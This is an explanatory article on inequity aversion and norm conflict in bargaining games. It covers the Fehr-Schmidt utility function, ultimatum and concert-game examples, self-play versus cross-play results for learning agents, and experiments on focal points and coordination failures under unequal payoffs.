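# Inequity Aversion and Norm Conflict in Cooperative Games

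## Games with more than one way to cooperate

Inequity aversion is a preference that lowers an agent's utility (a measure of how much it wants an outcome) when its payoff differs from the payoffs of others. It combines envy, a dislike of earning less than others, with guilt, a dislike of earning more. Economists use it to explain why people turn down money when someone else would get much more. AI researchers have built it into learning agents in the hope that they would cooperate better, and in some games they do. In other games, it can lead an agent to refuse a deal that would have left everyone better off. The result depends a good deal on how many ways the players can cooperate and who earns more in each.

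*An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2004) gives the example of two firms that have merged but still run different computer systems. Both do better if they share a system, but each wants the shared system to be the one it already has. Neither firm is tempted to cheat, and they disagree only about which system to use. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes this sort of situation, in which two people have a chance to "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Its examples include trade between two nations and wage talks between an employer and a union.

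### Why the prisoner's dilemma is the easier case

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. A Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium, is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no player can do better without another doing worse. An equilibrium needn't be efficient, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example.

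Two suspects in separate cells must each choose whether to keep quiet or inform on the other. If both keep quiet, each gets a payoff of 2. If both inform, each gets 1. If only one informs, the informer gets 3 and the other gets 0. Informing gives a higher payoff whatever the other suspect does (3 rather than 2 if the other keeps quiet, 1 rather than 0 if the other informs), so the only equilibrium is for both to inform, even though both would do better if both kept quiet. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. Osborne finds the same structure in price wars, arms races and farmers overgrazing common land.

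In the prisoner's dilemma, it is hard to get the suspects to cooperate but easy to see that cooperating means both keeping quiet. That outcome has the highest total payoff and is also the best for whichever player does worst. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for informing, so mutual silence can also be an equilibrium. Repetition can support unequal arrangements too, such as one suspect informing every tenth time while the other tolerates it. But both players face the same choices and payoffs, so they would both think of equal treatment first.

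The merging firms, however, face a bargaining problem, which Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. Once both firms use the same system, whether it is the first firm's or the second's, neither gains by switching alone. A firm that holds out for its own system could be described as defecting or as proposing a good way to cooperate. The thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that "cooperate" and "defect" lose their obvious meaning when the players can share a surplus in many ways.

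The disagreement outcome is what the players get if they fail to reach an agreement. For the firms, it's two incompatible systems. Nash assigned this outcome a value of zero for both sides and measured every gain from that point.

Conflicting preferences make it harder to agree on a way to cooperate than in ordinary coordination problems. Drivers, for example, have to agree on a side of the road, but hardly anyone cares which side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that when agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In a bargaining problem, the agents prefer different plans, so each wants to be the one who announces the plan.

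### One game, several fair answers

The smallest game that shows the difficulty is a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together. Player 1 prefers Bach, player 2 prefers Stravinsky, and both would hate to end up at different concerts. Stastny and colleagues use these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
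| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are efficient equilibria. To choose between them the players need a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for the group. The utilitarian rule adds up the payoffs. The egalitarian rule looks at the lowest payoff. Nash's rule multiplies the two players' gains over the disagreement outcome, which here is zero. The players could also toss a coin that both can see and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, so the coin toss belongs in the comparison:

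| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both go to Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin toss (expected) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each rule leads to a different outcome. The product of the two players' payoffs is 4 at either concert, but a lottery between the concerts gives a higher expected-payoff product. If a coin toss selects Bach with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*. Their product is 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is highest when the coin is fair (*p* = ½).

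All of these answers are defensible, but not every answer would be. Stastny and colleagues consider a game whose two efficient equilibria give payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 would prefer the second, but its total is much smaller, the gap between the players is larger, and the worse-off player gets less. No impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which, would favour it. Welfare functions can therefore rule out a demand like player 2's, but they can't settle the concert game, where different impartial functions favour different equilibria.

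Suppose player 1 follows the utilitarian rule and player 2 the egalitarian one. Player 1 goes to Bach, player 2 goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. This failure doesn't require selfishness. Each player here holds the rule that suits them, but they would also fail if they swapped rules. Player 1 would then go to Stravinsky for player 2's sake, player 2 would go to Bach for player 1's sake, and both would again get nothing.

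This is a norm conflict, a situation in which agents follow different and incompatible norms, each of them defensible. A norm is a rule for which joint behaviour is acceptable and how to respond to deviations. For example, "Always go to Bach, and keep going to Bach if the other player doesn't turn up" is one norm, and the same rule with Stravinsky in place of Bach is another.

Choosing at random does not solve the players' coordination problem unless they share a coin. In the equilibrium where each randomises privately, player 1 chooses Bach two times in three and player 2 chooses it one time in three, so they choose the same option only four times in nine. Player 1 then expects a payoff of about 1.33 and player 2 about 0.67. Each would do better by accepting the other's preferred option, which would give player 1 a payoff of 2 or player 2 a payoff of 1.

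### Why symmetry helps

Changing the payoffs to (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky removes most of the problem. The game is then symmetric, meaning that for every pair of payoffs the players can reach, they can also reach the same pair swapped. A fair coin gives each player an expected 2.5. The total is 5 whichever concert they attend, so a utilitarian loses nothing by using the coin. The coin also raises the lowest expected payoff from 2 to 2.5 and the product of the expected payoffs from 6 to 6.25. A player doesn't need to know which of these welfare functions the other one holds, because the coin is acceptable under all of them.

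If the game repeats, the players don't need a coin, because they can alternate between the outcomes so that their totals even out. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) studies a similar game with the same payoffs, except that players score only if they choose different options. It identifies alternation as the outcome that is both fully efficient and fair over time. People tend to find this solution, but some artificial agents don't. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models are surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, chose its own favourite in every round of Bach or Stravinsky.

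Taking turns doesn't equalize payoffs in the asymmetric game. Alternating between (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives player 1 an average of 3 and player 2 an average of 1.5, and the gap in their totals grows with every pair of rounds. The only efficient way to keep the totals equal is to go to Stravinsky every time, which lowers the pair's combined payoff from 5 to 4 per round. The utilitarian and the egalitarian disagree about whether equality is worth that loss.

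Whether the game is asymmetric depends on whether the two players' payoffs can be compared. Adding 4 to 1, or calling 1 the lower of the two, assumes that both payoffs are on the same scale. Nash didn't assume this. In his theory, each person's utility scale is arbitrary, and multiplying it by a positive number changes nothing of substance. If player 2's payoffs are doubled, the two concerts give (4, 2) and (2, 4), so the game is symmetric and a fair coin is the obvious compromise. By Nash's definition, the game was already symmetric before the doubling. A utilitarian or an egalitarian would object that the doubling discards the information that matters, which is who gets more.

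Nash's own worked example shows how far apart these views are. Two people swap possessions, and the swap with the highest product of gains gives one of them a gain of 12 and the other a gain of 5. On Nash's view, comparing these two gains has no meaning, even though they look lopsided. A theory of inequity-averse agents has to assume that payoffs are comparable, because an agent can only dislike earning less than its partner if the two payoffs can be compared.

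Side payments remove much of the problem. Suppose the payoffs in the asymmetric game are dollars and the players care about nothing else. If they both go to Bach and player 1 gives player 2 $1.50, each ends up with $2.50. The total is still 5, the lowest payoff is higher than at Stravinsky, and the product, 6.25, is higher than the coin's, so all three rules now accept the same deal. Nash found more generally that when money is a good measure of what both bargainers want and they can pay each other, his solution gives them equal profits. The problem is harder when side payments are impossible or the parties can't agree on what a concession is worth.

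### Inequality and inequity

Inequality is a gap in payoffs, and the gap is inequitable only if somebody judges it unfair. The outcome (4, 1) is unequal by three units, but calling it inequitable requires a judgement about what each player ought to get. If player 1 paid for both tickets and drove three hours to the concert, both players might consider (2, 2) the unfair outcome.

Formal models mostly skip this judgement. Despite the name, the usual formula for inequity aversion subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap in payoffs, regardless of who worked harder or needed more. Equal payoffs are in effect its standard of fairness. That's fairly harmless in a symmetric game, where equal treatment leaves nobody worse off and most fairness rules lead to it anyway. In the asymmetric game, equality is one of the positions in dispute. A designer who makes an agent strongly averse to payoff gaps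 therefore pushes it towards Stravinsky, perhaps without meaning to pick a side.

### Learning agents, self-play and cross-play

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes some part of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

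E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with γ at least 0 and below 1.

The designer writes the agent's reward, so they can make the agent inequity-averse simply by subtracting a term for the gap between its reward and the other agents' rewards.

Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with, while cross-play tests them with partners from a separate training run. To compute the standard cross-play score, researchers take two separately trained pairs, match the first player of each pair with the second player of the other, and average the two results. If the self-play score is much higher than the cross-play score, the agents rely on habits that their new partners don't share.

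*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers and earn a perfect score. The lever they settle on varies by chance between training runs, so agents from different runs usually pull different levers. Two agents choosing at random among the nine would average about 0.11 points. The paper proposes a method called other-play, which trains each agent with a partner whose labels for the interchangeable levers have been shuffled. The agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both players can single out, and scores 0.9 both with its training partner and with agents from other runs.

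Other-play depends on the levers being interchangeable and on both players being happy with any match. In the asymmetric concert game, no relabelling leaves the game unchanged, so other-play has no symmetries to randomize over. The players also prefer different outcomes.

Hammond and colleagues produced a similar failure with language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on examples of American driving, in which drivers pulled over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on examples of Indian driving, in which drivers pulled over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. The models were weak by current standards and 40 runs is a small sample, but it's hard to see how greater capability alone would have helped, since each model did what it had learned and either convention would have worked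 if both had followed it.

Most cross-play experiments pair agents trained by the same program with different random seeds. This may not be a much easier test than pairing agents from two companies. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) varied the details of the training code for other-play and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions, a negligible difference. However, the study tested only one basic learning algorithm and one game, in which all the agents shared a single reward.

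Two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them may have different ideas of a fair deal. For that reason, Stastny and colleagues measure cross-play both between agents trained on the same welfare function and between agents trained on different ones. Cooperation suffers most when the welfare functions differ.

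## How inequity aversion changes which outcomes an agent accepts

An agent that cares only about its own payoff accepts any deal that gives it more than it would get without one. An inequity-averse agent rejects some of those deals, and how many it rejects depends on the strength of its envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the formula that most later work uses. They wanted to explain why people share quite evenly in two-person bargaining but accept very unequal outcomes in competitive markets.

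### The Fehr-Schmidt function

Suppose player *i* earns xᵢ and the other player earns xⱼ. Player *i*'s utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second is the penalty for envy, which is α times how far the player is behind, or zero if the player isn't behind. The third is the penalty for guilt, which is β times how far the player is ahead. In the Bach outcome (4, 1) of the concert game, Player 1 is ahead by 3 and Player 2 is behind by 3. If both players have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, Player 1 values the outcome at 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 and Player 2 values it at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

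In a group of *n* players, each player adds up the penalties for the gaps between their own payoff and everyone else's, then divides by *n* − 1 so that inequality doesn't weigh more just because the group is bigger. Gaps between two other players don't count.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. They rule out β = 1 as implausible because a player would then be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. A player who is ahead will give the other player a dollar only if β is above 0.5, since the gift costs the giver a dollar and closes the gap by two. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that α is at least as large as β, but they put no upper limit on it. A player with α = 1 will give up a dollar to cost a richer player two dollars, and a player with α = 4 will do so to cost the richer player only $1.25.

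### Turning down money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer proposes how to split a fixed sum with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

Let the sum be 1 and the responder's share be *s*. If *s* is below one half, the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts only if

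s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

This threshold stays below one half however large α gets. A responder offered more than half always accepts, because the guilt is always smaller than the gain when β is below 1. The table lists the thresholds for four levels of envy and the share of people Fehr and Schmidt assigned to each.

| Envy (α) | Smallest share accepted | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything | 30% |
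| 0.5 | 1/4 | 30% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 30% |
| 4 | 4/9 | 10% |

Given these thresholds, a selfish proposer who doesn't know which kind of responder they face does best by offering a third. Responders accept that offer 90% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. An offer of a quarter succeeds only 60% of the time and earns an expected 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, while an offer of four ninths always succeeds but earns only 0.56. A proposer with β above 0.5 would offer half even to a responder who would take less.

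People make fairly generous offers. Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from earlier experiments and found that 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money, while 3.8% were below 20%. Hardly anyone offered more than half. Raising the stakes made little difference. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income, 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%. Responders often rejected low offers, and the lower the offer, the more often they rejected it. Some of the generosity wasn't strategic, though. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reports that several research teams found that proposers typically offer more than they believe the responder would require.

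An envious responder gains from rejecting a low offer because rejection leaves both players with nothing. Envy has much less effect when rejecting the offer wouldn't stop the proposer from making a deal. Suppose one proposer faces several responders, and any responder who accepts has a chance of getting the deal. If someone else is going to accept a very low offer, refusing it doesn't prevent the inequality, so even a very envious responder might as well accept too. In an experiment of this kind that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the fifth and last round. That was a single small study, but it suggests that an agent's willingness to refuse depends partly on whether it has competitors.

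### How strong envy and guilt are

The shares in the table are rough guesses that Fehr and Schmidt chose to match ultimatum-game results. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. It finds an average α of 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and an average β of 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396). A responder with the average α would reject any offer below about 24% of the money.

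The estimates vary widely. Of the 145 estimates of α (envy), 57 were zero or negative, meaning the subjects didn't mind having less than the other person or even preferred it. Guilt (β) was at least as strong as envy in 83 of the 140 cases where both were measured, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. Correcting for possible publication bias would also reverse the order of the averages, making β (0.400) larger than α (0.340), although Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias.

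### Settling one dispute and blocking another

In the asymmetric concert game, the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players go to Bach, (2, 2) if both go to Stravinsky, and zero for each if they mismatch. Player 2 values the Bach outcome at 1 − 3α, which is below zero once α exceeds 1/3. Player 2 then prefers a mismatch to meeting at Bach, so going to Stravinsky is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does. If player 1 knows this, player 1 goes to Stravinsky too.

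Guilt can lead to the same result. Player 1 values Bach at 4 − 3β and Stravinsky at 2, and so prefers Stravinsky once β exceeds 2/3. Both players then have the same favourite and only need to coordinate on it. Guilt is much less likely than envy to have this effect, because in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution 70% of people have an α of at least 0.5, while nobody has a β above 0.6.

In this game the preference makes agreement easier because it removes one of the two rival solutions, though the pair gives up some combined payoff. Player 2 also benefits from being known as envious. Suppose player 1 is selfish, has to choose first, and knows only Fehr and Schmidt's distribution. Player 2 would follow player 1 to Bach 30% of the time, so choosing Bach is worth 1.2 on average, while choosing Stravinsky is worth a certain 2. Player 1 therefore chooses Stravinsky. This benefits even a player 2 who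 feels no envy, who therefore has good reason not to reveal that.

If the two concerts instead pay (4, 1) and (1, 4), neither outcome is equal, and each player wants the concert that pays them 4. A player with α above 1/3 refuses the other one. If both players are like this, neither concert is acceptable to both, and in a single round they get nothing, even though either concert would have paid both of them something. This happens in 49% of pairs drawn at random from Fehr and Schmidt's distribution. In another 42%, only one player is envious enough to refuse, and that player can get their favourite. The remaining 9% have the same bargaining problem as selfish players.

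A coin toss doesn't necessarily help. It gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5, but once the coin has landed, the loser would rather reject the outcome than get 1 while the winner gets 4. The toss works only if the players can commit to its result in advance, or if they care about fair chances rather than fair payoffs.

Fehr and Schmidt expected a similar problem in larger groups playing public goods games, in which members decide how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. If the pot is worth much more to some members than to others, equality and efficiency conflict. They predicted that if the difference is large enough, cooperation becomes impossible even when members can punish free riders.

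### Taking turns

If the (4, 1)/(1, 4) game repeats, the players can take turns and each average 2.5 per round. If they care about the gap in total payoffs, turn-taking is worth the full 2.5 to each player, because the totals even out.

If they judge each round separately, a player is ahead by 3 in half of the rounds and behind by 3 in the other half. The average value per round is then

½(4 − 3β) + ½(1 − 3α) = 2.5 − 1.5(α + β).

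With the average α and β from the meta-analysis, the value of turn-taking to the player is about 1.3. Inequity aversion reduces the value by nearly half, but the player still prefers turn-taking to no deal. With α = 1 and β = 0.6 the value is only 0.1, and it is negative once α + β exceeds 5/3.

Turn-taking can also break down when its average value is positive. Suppose both players have an α above 1/3 and plan to play two rounds, with player 2 getting the 4 first. In the second round, player 2 is supposed to accept 1. If the players judge each round separately, player 2 will refuse, and player 1, expecting this, has no reason to accept 1 in the first round. If they compare totals instead, player 2 enters the second round 3 ahead. Accepting brings both totals to 5, which is worth 5 to player 2, while refusing leaves player 2 with 4 − 3β, so player 2 accepts and the plan holds. In a longer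 game with no known last round, players who judge each round separately would have more reason to accept a bad one, since refusing could lose them later good ones.

The Fehr-Schmidt function takes a single payoff for each player, so whoever uses it has to choose what period that payoff covers. Designers of learning agents face the same choice when they decide which rewards to compare. This choice could matter more than the exact values of α and β.

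### What the agent expects from its partner

In a prisoner's dilemma, an inequity-averse agent's choice depends on what it expects its partner to do, whereas player 2 in the concert game could refuse Bach without guessing what player 1 would do. Economists write the payoffs as T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. In this example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

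If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 5β by defecting, because it would end up 5 ahead. If the partner defects, the agent gets −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Let *q* be the probability that the agent assigns to its partner cooperating. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, combines the two cases in one rule, under which the agent cooperates if

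qβ − (1 − q)α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / (T − S).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (1 + q)/5. The more the agent expects its partner to cooperate, the more guilt favours cooperation and the less envy counts against it. An agent that is sure its partner will cooperate needs a β of at least 0.4 to cooperate, but one that is sure its partner will defect never cooperates, however strong its guilt.

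For an agent with β = 0.6, envy determines how much trust it needs:

| Envy (α) | Lowest *q* at which the agent cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 4 | 95% |

Two agents who both have β = 0.6, and know it, are no longer in a dilemma. Each wants to match the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If only one of them feels enough guilt and they choose at the same time, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But Fehr and Schmidt point out that even a selfish agent will cooperate if it moves first and knows that its partner feels enough guilt to cooperate in return.

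Many people cooperate with strangers in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, which Capraro and colleagues list among the standard findings of the field. Under Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, however, inequity aversion predicts that nobody will. Only 40% of people in that distribution have a β above 0.4, so an agent with accurate beliefs can't think a random partner more than 40% likely to cooperate. Even an agent with no envy needs that probability to be at least 50% before it will cooperate.

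One possible reason is that people have inaccurate beliefs about each other. Hashidate allows for this and also argues that several levels of cooperation can each be self-fulfilling when people's beliefs are correct. In one numerical example, a population can settle at 0% or 86% cooperation, with an unstable point at 39%. But the example lets guilt (β) range up to 3, which breaks the rule that β must be below 1. If guilt ranges only from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, only the 0% level remains.

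Optimism about a partner's cooperation can't explain all cooperation either. Hashidate reports an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, in which 23% of people cooperated when R was 3. By the rule above, even someone certain that their partner would cooperate would need a β of at least 2/3 to cooperate, which is higher than any β in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution. Either some people feel more guilt than that distribution allows, or some cooperate for other reasons.

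### Other motives that could explain the same choices

Some people may want to raise the total payoff. In the simplest version of this motive, which Hashidate uses for most of the analysis, the agent values its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by a weight. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 and its partner gains 4, so a weight of 1/4 is enough. If the partner cooperates, the agent loses 2 by cooperating and the partner gains 3, so the weight must be at least 2/3. Such an agent is more willing to cooperate when it expects its partner to defect, which is the opposite of what inequity aversion implies. Evidence from games in which one player moves first favours inequity aversion on this point. Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies in which second movers often cooperated after the first mover cooperated, but almost never after the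 first mover defected.

Other people may care most about whoever is worst off. That motive is easy to confuse with inequity aversion, because both favour (2, 2) over (4, 1). They come apart when the alternative is no deal, as player 2's choices in the concert game show:

| What player 2 cares about | (4, 1) or (2, 2)? | (4, 1) or no deal? |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Own payoff and inequity, α above 1/3 | (2, 2) | No deal |
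| Own payoff plus more than half of player 1's | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| The lowest payoff | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |

Only inequity aversion makes player 2 refuse a deal that would leave both players better off. A designer who wants an agent to favour equal outcomes without rejecting unequal ones could have it care about the lowest payoff instead.

Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a model closer to Fehr and Schmidt's, in which people compare their payoff with the group's average rather than with each other member's payoff. Suppose three people earn 2, 5 and 8. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, the middle person loses no utility from inequity because 5 is the average. In Fehr and Schmidt's, that person loses 1.5(α + β) from envy of the person with 8 and guilt about the person with 2. Fehr and Schmidt object that comparison with the average can't explain whom people punish. A cooperator who earns less than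 the average because of one free rider could close the gap equally well by punishing another cooperator, yet most punishment falls on free riders. Fehr and Schmidt were defending their own model, but this does seem to be a real weakness of the alternative. The models differ much less when there are only two players.

A more serious challenge comes from reciprocity, the wish to reward people who meant well and punish those who didn't. The economist Matthew Rabin modeled this idea in 1993. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Blount that separated intentions from outcomes by having a random device make some of the ultimatum offers. Some responders rejected unequal offers even from the device, so they apparently disliked the inequality itself. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer. However, Fehr and Schmidt also cite two studies that found no effect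 of intentions.

Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is consistent with Blount's experiment. It reports an average α of 0.63 when people played games against each other and 0.12 when they chose between ways of dividing money (neither average is weighted for precision). In an ultimatum game, the first figure would imply a threshold of about 28% and the second about 10%. People seem to mind being behind much more when someone else helped cause it. If so, player 2 might refuse Bach when player 1 insists on it but accept it when a coin toss selects it, and a coin toss could help even players who look too envious to accept its result.

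Fehr and Schmidt reply that their function can account for intentions indirectly. People usually infer bad intentions from unequal results, so someone who wants to punish unkindness will act as if they disliked getting less than others. This defence is reasonable as long as people choose the offers, but it implies that an α measured in an ultimatum game may be too high for situations where nobody chose the inequality.

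The effects of wording are harder to explain with inequity aversion. In one experiment that Capraro and colleagues review, responders were more likely to turn down an offer when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another, people chose between an equal division and one with a higher total. They were more likely to choose the equal division when it was described as "more fair", and the one with the higher total when that was described as "more generous". The payoffs were the same under either description, so no function of payoffs alone can explain the difference.

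### Whether one pair of weights describes a person

Fehr and Schmidt fitted their distribution of envy and guilt to ultimatum games and used it to predict behavior in other games. For public goods games without punishment, the distribution implies that almost nobody will contribute by the end. In earlier experiments with 1,042 subjects, 73% contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment where people could pay to punish free riders, about 80% contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four would include people with enough envy and guilt to sustain full cooperation, which they considered roughly consistent with the result.

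The 61% figure depends on the strong assumption that the most envious people also feel the most guilt. Nunnari and Pozzi found a correlation between α and β of only 0.04. If the two weights are independent, the same calculation gives about 24%, which matches the experiment poorly.

The formula also predicts poorly when one person alone decides how much of a sum to give to another. Because its penalties are linear, it implies that people with β above 0.5 give half and everyone else gives nothing. In one such experiment, about 60% of people gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the problem and suggest replacing the straight line for guilt with a curve, which would allow intermediate gifts but complicate the function.

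*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) measured both inequity-aversion weights for each subject and tested whether they predicted that subject's behaviour in other games. Inequity aversion had some predictive power for the group as a whole but predicted individual behaviour less well. The model seemed to capture different motives in different games, and these motives were only weakly correlated within a person.

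Hashidate cites a more optimistic result from Hedegaard, Kerschbamer, Müller and Tyran (2021), who found that people's preferences about how to divide money are stable across games and over time. The two findings may be compatible, because a person could have a steady attitude to unequal payoffs and still react differently to unkind treatment, and an ultimatum game measures both at once. Fehr and Schmidt expected a person's inequity aversion to differ between a personal matter with a friend and a business deal with a stranger. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular partner will accept (4, 1) should therefore measure its envy in a similar bargaining situation, and shouldn't infer its guilt from the result.

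## Why unequal payoffs make people miss a shared solution

Two people who would each accept either of two concerts still have to turn up at the same one. If they can't talk beforehand, each has to guess where the other will go. People are often good at this when they don't care which outcome they reach, but much worse when each outcome pays one of them slightly more, even if the difference is far too small for anyone to refuse an outcome out of envy.

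The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people in this position look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both and that each therefore expects the other to choose. It may stand out because of its payoffs or because of something unrelated to them, such as its name. Schelling thought focal points would work even when the players prefer different outcomes, because a sensible player would rather take the smaller share than get nothing. He expected them to matter in ordinary negotiations too. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review, explains that negotiators with a fixed deadline eventually have to guess what the other will do. If both know what they would settle on at that point, that outcome should also shape their earlier talks.

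### What a ten-cent difference does

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested Schelling's idea with a simple game. Two anonymous students from the same class each chose X or Y, and they earned money only if they chose the same letter. The instructions, reproduced in the paper's *Web Appendix*, stated that matching was in both players' interest. In one version, matching on either letter paid each player $5. In the others, matching on X paid player 2 more and matching on Y paid player 1 more.

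| X pays (player 1, player 2) | Y pays | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Coordination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

The coordination rate is the chance that a randomly drawn player 1 and a randomly drawn player 2 chose the same letter. With equal payoffs, most people picked X, apparently because it stood out more. In all three unequal games, the coordination rate was below 50%, the rate expected if each player had tossed a coin.

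When the payoffs differed by ten cents, most people chose the letter that favoured their partner, but when they differed by $1 or $5, most chose the letter that favoured themselves. If both players favour their partner, or both favour themselves, they choose different letters.

An unpaid version gave a similar result. Students imagined meeting at either the Sears Tower in Chicago or the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. When meeting at either building was worth $100 to each player, 90% chose the Sears Tower, for a coordination rate of 82%. Adding a dollar to one player's payoff at each building cut the rate to about 52%.

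The experimenters call these games asymmetric because each outcome gives the players unequal payoffs. But the games are symmetric in the sense that matters for the concert game, so a shared coin toss or turn-taking would be an obvious compromise. These players had no shared coin and chose only once, so they had no way to use the symmetry, and it apparently did not help them much.

*Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) replicated the result by running the X and Y games with 142 students in Germany. The coordination rate was 93% with equal payoffs and 49% to 50% in the three unequal games. Unlike in the earlier experiment, players did not tend to choose their partner's favourite when payoffs differed by ten cents. A small majority chose their own favourite at every size of difference.

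Larger rewards helped people use a label to coordinate when payoffs were equal but not when they were unequal, which suggests that the failure isn't just a lack of thought over small sums. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, varied the stakes for 288 students, who each chose A or B once. With equal payoffs, the coordination rate was 75% at £0.50, 72% at £5 and 96% at £15. When each outcome paid one player a fifth more than the other (£15 and £18, for example), the rate was about 50% at every stake.

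People outside the laboratory rarely know exactly what a deal is worth to someone else. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on whether hiding payoffs helps people coordinate. Two players saw two discs on a table and each claimed discs without talking. A disc might be worth £10 to one player and £11 to the other. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games each player had one disc nearer their own side, suggesting an obvious division. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who knew both, and possibly worse. When neither player knew the exact payoffs, the position of the discs helped more, but still less than when both knew that the discs were worth the same.

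### Envy or a wrong guess

Inequity aversion doesn't fit these failures, which were most common when the payoffs differed by only ten cents. In that game, player 1 values matching on X at 5 − 0.1α under the Fehr-Schmidt function, where α measures envy, and would prefer a mismatch only if α were above 50. The threshold falls to 5 when the difference is $1, and to 1 when it is $5. The most envious people in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution have an α of 4, so envy should make nobody refuse to match on X at ten cents or a dollar, and only about one person in ten at $5.

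Guilt doesn't explain why people gave way at ten cents either, because a player with β below 1 still prefers their own favourite. Concern for the partner's payoff would lead someone to give way only if they valued the partner's money more than their own.

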